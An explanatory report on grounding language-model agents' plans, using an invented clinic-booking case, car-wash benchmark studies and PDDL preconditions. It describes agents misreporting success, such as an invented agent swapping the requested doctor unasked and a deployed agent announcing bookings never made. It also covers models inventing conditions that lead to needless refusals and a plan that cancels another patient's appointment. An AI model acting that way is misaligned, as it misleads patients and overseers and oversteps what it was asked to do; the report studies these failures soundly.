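# Grounding language-model plans in the real world: when an action that works on the data is impossible or unwanted in practice

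## The appointment example and five tests of a plan

A language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A language-model agent connects the model to other software so that it can act as well as write. The model reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a calendar or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next step. Grounding here means matching the actions a model proposes to what can and should happen in its actual situation. Agents need it because a plan can read well and run without an error message, yet be impossible to carry out in practice or unwelcome to the people it concerns.

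Booking appointments is a useful example because the task is simple and agents now do it for real patients. Amazon's Connect Health service can handle clinics' incoming phone calls on its own, according to Kayser (2026) in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*. Hughes (2026) reports in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* that the scheduling company has opened its platform to outside agents, which must register and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel. A co-founder of Sierra, which sells agents to businesses, said in November 2026 that one of its agents had doubled mammogram bookings in an outreach effort. He did not say how many of those patients went on to have the screening, and Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) is about that gap.

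### How an agent works

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, a booking agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system first gives the model the date and time, the patient's identity, the limits of the job and the rules for using tools. A filter then checks the patient's message for emergencies and requests for medical advice, which get a fixed reply. Everything else goes to the model, which either writes an answer or requests a tool call, such as a search for open slots on a certain date. Ordinary code checks the call, runs it and adds the result to the conversation, which goes back to the model. This repeats for up to ten rounds, until the model produces a final answer for the patient.

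The code around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, turns a text predictor into an agent. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. At step t, the agent has a task prompt P and a history h_t of everything it has done and read. It selects an action a_t, the environment returns an observation, both are added to the history, and the cycle repeats. On this account, the tools belong to the environment rather than the agent, and the agent learns about its surroundings only through the tools' descriptions and results. That restriction causes much of the trouble in grounding plans. For example, a booking agent can't notice that a doctor's coat is missing from its hook, as a receptionist could, unless a tool reports it.

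The action space is the set of actions an agent can take with its tools and the inputs they allow. CareConnect has eight tools. They find open slots, book, move and cancel appointments, list a patient's appointments, list the doctors in a department, email a confirmation, and look up information about the building, the doctors and laboratory tests. In the simulated clinic in *Worse Together* (2026), a study of agents that work in teams, an agent can also briefly hold a slot, check whether a particular doctor accepts a patient's insurance, ask the insurer to authorize a referral, or add the patient to a waitlist. A patient whose preferred time is taken could therefore join a waitlist through one agent but not the other, even with the same doctor, because the agents were given different tools.

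The remaining two terms are state and record. The state is how the world is at a given moment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls it latent, meaning the agent does not see it directly. The survey writes O(o_t | s_t, a_t) for the probability that the agent receives observation o_t when the state is s_t and it takes action a_t. For a booking agent, s_t includes whether a doctor will be in the building on Tuesday morning, and o_t is a line from a calendar. An action can also run without changing the world. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), another survey, gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing, because of a slow network or a system error.

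The calendar is a record, meaning what a database shows about the world. Usually the record matches the world, but when it doesn't, an agent that reads only the record can't tell. Zocdoc's *Ending Ghost Networks* (2026) describes a patient calling doctors from an official directory that lists dozens of them. One number goes unanswered, another is disconnected, and a third belongs to a practice that no longer takes her insurance. The scene is an illustration, and Zocdoc has a product to sell, but it shows how a well-formed database entry can fail to get a patient an appointment.

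### The request for Dr Osei

The following case is invented, and no documented incident lies behind it. A patient asks a clinic's agent for 30 minutes with Dr Osei on Tuesday at 10:00. The calendar holds this:

| Doctor | Time | Calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei | Tuesday 10:00 | taken |
| Dr Osei | Tuesday 15:00 | free |
| Dr Osei | Thursday 10:00 | free |
| Dr Lind | Tuesday 10:00 | free |

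The agent finds that another patient has Dr Osei's slot. It does not try Dr Osei's other times. It books Dr Lind for Tuesday at 10:00, receives a confirmation from the software and reports success.

Such clashes are common in tests, although the workaround in this example is invented. When Hasan and colleagues tested CareConnect on 680 synthetic scenarios, it failed 56. The largest group of failures, 21, involved incompatible requirements, such as a named doctor on a date when that doctor had no openings, and the agent ran out of turns before negotiating an alternative. Getting stuck is a different failure from quietly booking someone else, and GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current systems. CareConnect's design is more instructive. It binds each slot's identifier to a doctor, so the software cannot enter Dr Lind's slot under Dr Osei's name. This prevents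 mix-ups, but the agent can still choose Dr Lind's slot and book it correctly when the patient asked for someone else.

How much written instructions help depends on what they require. The telehealth rules in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated customers, require the agent to check a provider's availability before scheduling. The Lind booking satisfies that rule, because Dr Lind is available. In a sample rescheduling procedure from *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the agent asks the customer for a preferred new date before looking for slots. An agent with a similar rule for new bookings would have resolved the case by going back to the patient.

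### Five tests

What exactly is wrong with the Lind booking? "It failed" is too coarse, since a good deal of it worked. Five separate tests give a better answer:

1. A plan is *plausible* if it reads as sensible text.
2. An action is *executable* if the software accepts it and runs it.
3. An action is *feasible* if it can come about in the world, whatever the record shows.
4. An action is *acceptable* if the user wants it and the people it affects have agreed to it, or one could fairly ask them to bear it.
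5. An action is *effective* if its intended result came about in the world.

The booking is plausible, because receptionists offer a colleague's slot every day and "Dr Lind can see you on Tuesday at ten" is an ordinary thing for them to say. It is also executable, since the slot was open, the identifier was valid, and a confirmation came back. Whether it is feasible depends on facts that aren't in the confirmation, such as whether Dr Lind is on leave or treats the patient's complaint. The example assumes that Dr Lind will be there and can treat it, so the appointment can take place and the booking passes the third test too.

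It fails the fourth test because the patient asked for Dr Osei and nobody checked whether another doctor would do. Dr Osei may have treated this patient for ten years, or the patient may have picked the name off a list and care only about the time. The request named a doctor and a time without ranking them, so the agent couldn't tell which it was free to change. If the patient had said "anyone, as long as it's Tuesday at ten", the same tool call would have made the same calendar entry, and the booking would have been fine. The calendar therefore can't show whether the booking was acceptable, and the agent needed to ask the patient.

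The verdict on the fifth test cannot be final when the agent reports success, because the appointment is not until Tuesday. But the patient intended to get half an hour with Dr Osei, and this booking cannot bring that about. The patient ultimately wanted to get well, and Dr Lind may help with that as well as anyone. The patient may even be glad of the change on the day, but that would be luck. The test has to start from the request as the patient made it, because an agent that may redescribe the goal until its own action fulfils it can never fail.

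The agent's report of success therefore rests on the second test alone. Engineers who test agents already treat such reports with suspicion. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that Polaris, a deployed agent that calls patients, told them about bookings the system had not made at a rate of 0.49% across thousands of audited scheduling interactions.

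Unlike those, the Lind booking exists. A stricter check would still catch it. Banerjee describes one in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*. It comes from the software company Salesforce and compares the final state of the customer database with the state the task called for. In one example, an appointment must exist with the correct technician. Banerjee calls a correct final state necessary but not sufficient, because an agent may reach it with a forbidden tool or damage another customer's record on the way. The check works well for a benchmark, since its designers decide in advance who the correct technician is, but at a clinic only the patient can say whether Dr Lind counts as correct.

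### Where the tests come apart

The tests would be of little use if they always gave the same answer. Small changes to the example separate them.

Suppose the agent had written its plan, to book Dr Osei for Tuesday at 10:00, before it looked at the calendar. The plan would be very plausible, since it repeats the request, but the software would reject it because another patient has the slot.

Now suppose the agent books Dr Osei for Tuesday at 15:00. The software accepts the booking, but Dr Osei is away on a training course that afternoon and nobody has blocked out the time in the calendar. The booking is executable but not feasible, because it requires the doctor to be present and the calendar wrongly shows that the doctor will be.

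The original booking was feasible but not acceptable. In the last case, the agent does everything right. It offers Dr Osei's two free times, the patient chooses Thursday at 10:00, and Dr Osei is at work and expecting the visit. On Thursday morning the patient's car won't start. The appointment could have happened and everyone had agreed to it, so the booking was feasible and acceptable, but not effective. No calendar entry or consent form would have shown beforehand that the car would fail.

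The same distinctions arise in real clinics. Health Data Management notes that a patient with a mammogram booking may still find that the location is inconvenient, that insurance does not cover the exam, or that another office has yet to send a required order. The inconvenient location is a problem of acceptability, and the missing order is a problem of feasibility because the exam cannot go ahead without it. Insurance could be either, depending on whether the patient is able and willing to pay. The article suggests that a provider count how many patients were eligible, how many the agent reached, how many accepted a slot and how many completed the exam. Sierra charges its customers when an agent gets something done, so what they pay depends on which of these counts as the result, and a calendar entry is the easiest to count.

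A plan can fail one test and still pass later ones. Dr Osei's ten o'clock patient may have just cancelled, or the front desk may know that Dr Osei often starts early and would see someone at half past nine. Anyone could find out by phoning the clinic. The call is feasible, hardly anyone would object to it, and it might well get the patient the appointment. But it is not executable for CareConnect, because none of the agent's eight tools can dial a number.

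An agent may choose the best option in its action space and still do worse than a person with a phone. The fault then lies with the action space, and better reasoning over the same eight tools won't fix it. Designers can add a tool or let the agent pass the case to someone who has more options. For example, the customer-support procedure mentioned above has the agent offer a handoff to a human for requests it does not support, such as a cancellation.

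### Three meanings of "grounding"

Writers on language models use the word "grounding" for at least three things, and two of them concern other problems.

The oldest use is about meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the system itself, not just to the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to. He proposed building symbols up from the senses, using internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto the eye and learned detectors for the features that mark out a category, such as horses.

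Researchers disagree about whether language models have this problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds that text, like any other set of symbols, is ungrounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think some models can overcome the problem. They distinguish five notions of grounding and argue that only one, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it refers to, bears on intrinsic meaning. In their view, some models have the right kind of causal history to have that connection, especially models that developers have adjusted with human feedback, and a model needs neither a camera nor a body to have it. The appointment example doesn't depend on who is right, because a human receptionist who knows who Dr Osei is can still book Dr Lind without asking.

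A second use of the term concerns evidence. In Anthropic's guide, a research agent's answer is grounded when the sources the agent retrieved support the claims in the answer. This is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, the relation between expressions and the information in a knowledge base. Checking for this kind of grounding is useful, but it would not have saved the patient's appointment, because the calendar fully supports the claim "Dr Lind is free on Tuesday at ten".

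The third use, which is the subject here, ties actions to a situation. Gu, Deng and Su (2022) come close to this in *Don't Generate, Discriminate*, where they ask for plans that an environment can execute to fulfil a request made in ordinary language. A search program explores the environment, in their experiments a large knowledge base, and proposes only plans that will run there. A language model then scores how plausible each plan is as a reading of the request. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), which had models write plans for everyday human activities, also judged executability and correctness separately. Researchers have therefore distinguished for years between a plan that sounds right and a plan that runs.

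Of the three works, *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) divides grounding most finely. Its agent operates simulated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Each action must be grounded in the task, meaning that it serves the instruction; in the state, meaning that it is feasible in the current state; and in the agent, meaning that the program that does the clicking and typing can accept it, which includes having the right format. If the task is to forward an email from Bob to Alice, task grounding yields the step "click on the email from Bob", state grounding finds the element of the page that is that email, and agent grounding puts the click into the required form. The model revises its output at each stage, and at the last one it may try up to three times to produce an action that runs.

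The division partly explains what went wrong with the Lind booking. The tool call had the right form, so agent grounding was in order, and the slot was in the calendar, so state grounding was too. The fault lies in task grounding, since the instruction named Dr Osei and a model that compared its action with the instruction could have noticed the difference. But the scheme provides no step in which the agent asks the patient whether the difference matters.

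Kim and colleagues also use "state" and "feasible" differently from this report. For them, the current state is the HTML of the web page, the code that defines what is on it, and an action is feasible if the page has the element it needs. In this report's terms, both state grounding and agent grounding belong to the test of being executable. That was reasonable for their experiments, because the inbox was simulated and there was no real email that might differ from what was on the screen. A clinic's calendar, however, describes real doctors and patients. The three kinds of grounding don't check whether Dr Osei is really in on Tuesday afternoon, whether the patient would agree to see Dr Lind, or whether anybody turns up.

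## Plausible: why a plan that reads well can be impossible

Language models could write sensible plans well before they could reliably carry them out. In early 2022, researchers measured this gap by asking models to plan household chores and then running the plans in a simulator.

### Household plans in a simulator

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, by Huang and colleagues, tested a language model's plans for 88 chores in seven homes in VirtualHome, a household simulator. A character in VirtualHome can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking to, opening and grabbing objects. The prompt contained one example chore with its steps, then the name of a new chore, such as "make breakfast". The model wrote the steps for the new chore without any view of the home or feedback on whether a step had worked.

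They scored the plans on executability and correctness. A plan was executable if the simulator could read every step and every step's preconditions held, meaning the things that must be true before an action can succeed. For example, the fridge must be open before the character can take milk from it. Ten people judged correctness, which meant whether the steps would get the chore done.

| Who wrote the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
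|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, steps translated | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, steps translated | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

The judges approved GPT-3's plans more often than plans by other people, yet only about one in thirteen of GPT-3's plans ran in the simulator. The approval comparison slightly favors GPT-3, because the people had to build their plans from the simulator's list of actions and GPT-3 had no such restriction.

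That freedom also caused many of the failures. A model might write "microwave the chocolate milk" when the simulator had no matching action or object, or "open TV" where it needed "switch on TV". Huang and colleagues therefore listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allowed. A second language model compared each step the planner wrote with this list and substituted the allowed step closest in meaning. The planner read the substitute before writing the next step. The researchers also replaced the fixed example with the one most similar to the new chore.

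Most plans now ran, but the judges' approval fell by 12 points for GPT-3 and 10 for Codex. Each score had a standard error of five to eight points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Some steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", had no single equivalent on the list. Other plans stopped early because the simulator lacked a necessary action, which is a fault in the simulator. Like the Lind booking, the procedure replaces an unavailable action with a similar one that the software accepts, and the replacement may no longer do what the user wanted.

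Later work showed that a planner can improve executability without sacrificing correctness. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) describes a planner that takes the simulated home into account. The planner raised executability by 310% and correctness by 147% over an earlier method in the same simulator, although in this case a program scored the plans.

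GPT-3 wrote its plan without feedback, but more recent agents that work in a loop, such as CareConnect, can recover from a failed step. If such an agent tries to take milk from a closed fridge, it gets an error message and can open the fridge. This helps only when the software checks the condition an action depends on. If a condition isn't written down and no tool reports it, the model has to identify it on its own.

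### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon tested four chat assistants. The user wanted to wash a car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The question works well as an experiment because it needs no expert knowledge. It leaves unstated that the car must be at the car wash, and the short distance it mentions suggests walking. Wunderlich (2026) put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to language models, and reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose driving on the first try. When each model answered ten more times, only five chose driving every time, and 33 never did.

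One of the 11 early successes was correct by chance. The response from Perplexity's Sonar was that driving 50 meters is cleaner than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. Its responses in all ten repeats contained the same argument but recommended walking. A correct answer to this question is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning took the car into account.

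Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed their experiments around that problem. They began with seven open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines and which therefore reveal the exact probability of each answer. After the question they added the word "Final:" and read off how likely the model was to continue with WALK or with DRIVE. The score is a difference of logarithms, known as log-odds:

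s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

In this version, the car wash was 100 meters away, and the researchers worded the question in six ways. A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. A positive score means walking is more likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7.

Six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (odds of about nine to one for walking) to +13.8 (about a million to one). The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which averaged −2.4. The researchers added two similar questions, about filling the tank at a nearby gas station and replacing a flat tire at a nearby shop. Across all three questions, the six models favored driving on 9 of 108 prompts.

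To see what was driving these answers, Li and colleagues varied the distance over 14 values from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they asked at the same distances about going to a coffee shop, where the car doesn't matter. Driving to the car wash is right at every distance, so a model that let the car settle the question would score below zero throughout. If the model instead treats the car as one consideration to weigh against the distance, its car wash scores should follow its coffee shop scores, moved by a roughly constant amount δ:

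s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

All seven models fit the second pattern. The two curves correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift toward driving was between 2.0 and 10.1 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored +8.4 for a coffee shop 10 meters away and +4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. It began to favor driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash. The need for the car affected its answer, but too weakly to outweigh a short distance. The other models that favored walking switched between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

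GPT-OSS-120B only slightly preferred walking when the coffee was 10 meters away (+0.9), so a shift of 2.5 points toward driving was enough to make it favor driving at every distance. Li and colleagues infer that it reaches its answer in the same way as the other models and is right only because it starts with a weaker preference for walking. The curve doesn't quite establish this, because a model that understood the problem perfectly might also favor driving more strongly as the distance grew, since at 10 kilometers there are two good reasons to drive. However, the same model chose driving in only one of ten tries in Wunderlich's test, which supports their doubts.

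The researchers also blanked out parts of the question. Every model moved toward driving when the distance was hidden. Hiding the goal of getting the car washed had a smaller effect, and its direction varied by model. The researchers treat this result as qualitative. The distance mattered 1.3 to 37 times as much as the goal, depending on the model, and these ratios changed when the researchers replaced the words with other text instead of a blank.

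### Conditions that models miss and conditions they imagine

A model could do well on questions like these by always choosing the more cautious option. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They score a model by how often it chooses the cautious option when the condition applies, minus how often it does so when the condition is absent. A model that always or never chooses the cautious option scores zero.

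The researchers tested ten models in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the condition applied, but 18% of the time it acted on a condition that wasn't there. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%. The people who checked the questions scored 96% and 10%, but these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which these people largely agreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro narrowly beat the human score, and the other nine models fell short.

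Models added nonexistent conditions at a similar rate whatever the subject, but they missed real ones mainly in questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination. They chose correctly in 73% of those cases and in at least 92% of cases for every other type of condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

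In a clinic, an agent that misses a requirement may book an appointment that can't happen, and one that invents a requirement might refuse a good slot or insist on a referral the patient doesn't need.

### How people and newer models answer

Wunderlich also had a survey company, Rapidata, put the original question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models beat that figure over ten runs. (The article gives the number of models that people outperformed as 48, but by its own scores it is 46.) The test comes from a vendor, Opper, which sells tools that are supposed to improve models' answers. The survey also doesn't show why more than a quarter of the respondents chose walking. They may have missed the point, read the question differently or tapped a button without much thought.

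A version of the car wash question also didn't qualify for the set of 100 pairs, even after a rewrite. To be included, a question needed at least four out of five people to agree on the answer, reasonable confidence in their choices and natural wording. Li and colleagues don't record which requirement the car wash question failed, so its exclusion doesn't prove that people find the answer unclear. But it is a reason not to assume that everyone answers it correctly.

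Newer models often get it right. Opper also runs a website where several models answer the same question, and in one undated poll there, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both chose driving. GPT-5.5 chose walking in one Opper poll and driving in another, where Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also chose driving.

Each of these is a single answer to a famous question. Claude Fable 5's answer included the phrase "a classic trick question", which suggests that its training data contained this puzzle or similar ones. Less familiar questions give better evidence. On the July questions about things that must be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were correct every time, while GPT-5.4 was correct 47% of the time. So by the summer of 2026 some models had largely stopped missing this kind of condition, at least when choosing between only two options.

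### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

Why would a model that can describe a car wash in detail send the owner there on foot? One explanation goes like this:

1. Language models learn about the world from text.
2. Text leaves out what everyone takes for granted.
3. So models don't learn such conditions, and their plans will miss them.

The first premise described GPT-3 almost completely. It is less complete now that developers also train models on images, people's ratings of their answers, and tasks where the model learns by trial and error. But text is still a model's main source of information when it advises someone about an errand.

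The household experiment supports the second premise. Huang and colleagues note that people may leave out obvious steps, such as opening the fridge, when they write instructions. Their judges sometimes overlooked such gaps too, and could accept "Go to bed" as a complete plan for "Go to sleep". They also cite an earlier check which found that only 64 of 100 plans people had written for the simulator contained every necessary step.

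People leave out a condition where it is obvious, but they may well write it down elsewhere, so the omission doesn't show that a model never learned it. A recipe leaves out the step of opening the fridge, but a fridge manual covers the door in detail. A model trained on both could learn that the door must be opened first and still fail to apply this when it plans a meal.

Asking a model directly about the condition can help distinguish the two accounts. A model that lacks the knowledge should fail the direct question too, while a model that has the knowledge but didn't use it should answer correctly. Changing how the model works through the problem, without adding any facts, might also bring out unused knowledge.

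Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 meters away. Some prompts included STAR, a template people use to prepare for job interviews. It requires the model to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

| Added to the question | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
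| Role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR template | 17 of 20 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The template helped far more than the facts did, even though it contains no information about cars and the facts included where the car was parked. Jo attributes this to the template making the model write down the goal before it answers. In all 17 successes with the template alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written down a goal that mentions the car, it is more likely to continue with "drive".

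Jo also challenged the wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the bare question. Jo acknowledges that the challenge gives a strong hint, but a model that had learned nothing about the condition would have had trouble using that hint.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in a larger study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, and surrounded each with figures that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, recognizing the problem and declining to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so in less than 30%, and models did worse when requests contained more figures. The researchers call this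 salience bias, meaning that conspicuous details distract models from the conditions that matter. These rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed.

Some responses mentioned the problem and then carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of all cases. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked about the same problem again without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new responses were correct for every model. This shows that a model can state a condition and fail to act on it. But the test covered only cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so a high rate was expected. It doesn't show whether the models had the knowledge in the many cases where they never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of responses even for Claude Opus 4.7.

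Looking inside the models could help with those cases. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the condition applies. The paper argues that the failures come from routing, meaning that the model represents the condition but the representation doesn't reach the part of the computation that produces the answer. It concludes that prompts cannot fix this and that developers must intervene inside the model. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rise from 0 to 17 out of 20 in Jo's results, unless the template made driving more likely for some other reason.

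The model may simply have favoured driving, because Jo never asked a version of the question in which walking was right, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues did include such cases when they tested three general prompts on four models. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the necessary conditions first, and the third to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model clearly improved the model's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, by four points. Wu and colleagues report large gains from similar prompts, but every request in their benchmark is impossible, so their scores don't show whether the prompts also made the models object to reasonable requests.

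Jo's second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), shows that a template that works alone can fail inside a longer prompt. Jo switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose driving in 20 out of 20 trials and then in 100 out of 100 when given only the short template prompt. Jo then put the same template inside the full prompt of InterviewMate, a job interview coaching program, which runs to more than 60 lines. The score fell to 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo didn't try the bare question on this model, so the perfect score may be partly due to the model rather than the template.

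Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the response began "Short answer: Walk", went through the template and ended by telling the user to drive. Answering first can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the condition that scored 0 out of 20, none of the responses mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the answer. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and either could have contributed to the failures.

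The drop is hard to explain by missing knowledge, because the same model, with the same knowledge of cars and car washes, was used in both settings. Together with the corrected answers in the first study, this suggests that the car wash failures are better explained by models not using what they know. A weaker form of the argument from text could still hold. People often write that short trips are better on foot but seldom have reason to write that the car must come along to the car wash, so a model could learn both facts and still give the first far more weight.

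Neither account explains the imagined conditions very well. A model that treats a lamp as if it were a couch has enough knowledge about heavy furniture and is certainly using it. It seems to have learned which answer usually goes with a type of question, and it gives that answer without checking whether the reason for it applies.

An appointment agent faces both problems, and they need different remedies. If asked, any current model could probably explain that a patient who names a doctor may care which doctor it is. An instruction to write down what the patient asked for before searching the calendar might make the agent use this knowledge, but a clinic would have to test it inside the agent's full prompt, and on patients who don't mind whom they see. No template will make a model mention Dr Osei's unrecorded training course if it never read about it, so someone at the clinic has to supply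 that information. But the clinic can't list everything that might prevent an appointment, which AI researchers call the qualification problem.

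## Executable and feasible: what the software knows about the world

Booking software needs a rule for which requests to accept, and that rule determines which bookings are executable. The rule can't cover every obstacle, so an executable booking may still be for an appointment that can't take place. This is less likely when the rule and the calendar cover more of the possible obstacles.

### A booking as preconditions and effects

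Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, found a compact way to write such rules in the early 1970s. Their system, STRIPS, described the world as a set of facts and each action by its preconditions and effects. PDDL, a planning language from 1998, extends the same scheme. A minimal booking action in PDDL looks like this:

```
(:action book
  :parameters (?p - patient ?d - doctor ?t - time)
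  :precondition (free ?d ?t)
  :effect (and (booked ?p ?d ?t)
               (not (free ?d ?t))))
```

The question marks introduce variables, so one rule covers every patient, doctor and time. The doctor must be free at that time. Afterward the booking exists and the doctor is no longer free.

In set notation, let pre(a) be the preconditions of action a, add(a) the facts it makes true and del(a) the facts it makes false. The action is applicable in state s if s contains all its preconditions, and it produces a new state s′:

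pre(a) ⊆ s

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The second line removes the deleted facts from the old state and puts in the added ones. A plan is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal.

Here is the example's calendar in this form, before and after the agent books Dr Lind:

| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Another patient has Dr Osei, Tuesday 10:00 | true | true |
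| Dr Osei is free, Tuesday 10:00 | false | false |
| Dr Osei is free, Tuesday 15:00 | true | true |
| Dr Osei is free, Thursday 10:00 | true | true |
| Dr Lind is free, Tuesday 10:00 | true | false |
| The patient has Dr Lind, Tuesday 10:00 | false | true |

The software rejects the requested booking because its precondition is false. It accepts the booking for Dr Lind's slot, whose precondition is true.

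If booking is the only action, the patient's exact request is impossible. Bookings only use up free slots, so no sequence of them can open Dr Osei's slot at ten on Tuesday. A few lines of code can check this, and solvers do the same kind of check for whole schedules.

An extra action can make the request possible in an unwelcome way. If the agent can cancel any appointment, it can cancel the other patient's visit and take the slot. This plan is valid until a designer adds the precondition that only the person who holds an appointment may cancel it. The goal also needs careful wording. If it is written as "the patient has an appointment on Tuesday at 10:00", booking Dr Lind satisfies it in one step.

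### What the calendar leaves out

A real visit has many more preconditions than the one in the booking rule. Dr Osei might not treat the patient's complaint, or might be on the training course that nobody recorded. The patient might have no way to reach the clinic at three in the afternoon.

These gaps need different repairs. The rule omits the complaint, so the clinic can add a precondition that the doctor treats it, along with a list of who treats what. Only the patient knows what transport they have, so the agent has to ask. The training course is harder to handle because a better rule isn't enough. The clinic could add the precondition that the doctor is not away, written `(not (away ?d ?t))`, but the software would still accept the booking because the calendar has no entry for the course.

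The software accepts the booking because of the closed-world assumption, the convention that anything the record does not list as true is false. Planning programs usually work this way, as do many databases. An airline relies on the same assumption when it treats anyone missing from the passenger list as having no seat.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital with rules written in PDDL. A patient can enter a bed only if it is free, unblocked, not dirty and in the right ward, and some patients need an isolation bed. The file for the first task lists two free beds and has no entries about dirt. The language models read an English version, written by GPT-5 and checked by the researchers, which calls both beds "clean and available". That is correct in the simulation, where a bed is dirty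 only if the file lists it as dirty. On a real ward, a missing entry might only mean that nobody has checked the bed.

Software can make the same inference from a calendar, where a free time is usually just a gap between entries. *Togedule* (Song, Ashktorab and Malone, 2025) describes a scheduling tool that uses GPT-4 to narrow down the meeting times each person sees. It notes that online calendars may lack appointments people never recorded and preferences they never disclosed, and concludes that a person still has to confirm the final time. This observation about existing tools isn't a measurement of how often calendars are wrong.

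The same researchers also found that a missing entry in a scheduling poll can make someone look busy when they are free, the opposite of what a missing appointment does in a calendar. In a study with ten freelancers, they had some participants mark when they could attend a meeting. When people saw every possible time, they often guessed which ones were promising and skipped the rest. When they saw only a few promising times, they were more likely to mark the ones that might work, not only those that definitely would. An unmarked time could therefore mean that the person was busy or that they hadn't bothered to mark it.

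A designer can choose between these errors by how they word a precondition. Under the closed-world assumption, "the doctor is not away" holds until someone records an absence, so the software will book Dr Osei during the course. "Someone has confirmed that the doctor will be in" fails until someone records a confirmation, so the software will turn patients away from usable slots whenever staff fall behind on confirmations. Most clinics would presumably accept the first risk for a routine visit, but they might choose differently for an operation that needs a surgeon, an anesthetist and a room at once.

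The assumption is safest for facts that the record itself creates. If every booking goes through one system, a slot with no booking in that system has no booking anywhere. The assumption is less safe for a doctor's whereabouts, because Dr Osei can leave the building without updating the calendar.

### Why the list of preconditions never ends

A clinic could respond by adding more preconditions, but it would never finish because of the qualification problem. In the standard example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are intact and fit together. Even if the rule includes all that, the boat might leak. Similarly, the appointment requires that the clinic has electricity, the doctor doesn't fall ill and the road is open, among other things.

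People assume that nothing unusual stands in the way of a plan until they learn otherwise. McCarthy's *Circumscription* proposes a formal rule for this kind of reasoning, which lets a program conclude that the facts it has are all the relevant ones. This conclusion is a conjecture that one new fact can overturn, whereas in ordinary logic new facts never invalidate a conclusion. McCarthy says a program might carry out a plan reached this way immediately, or might first look for facts that would change it.

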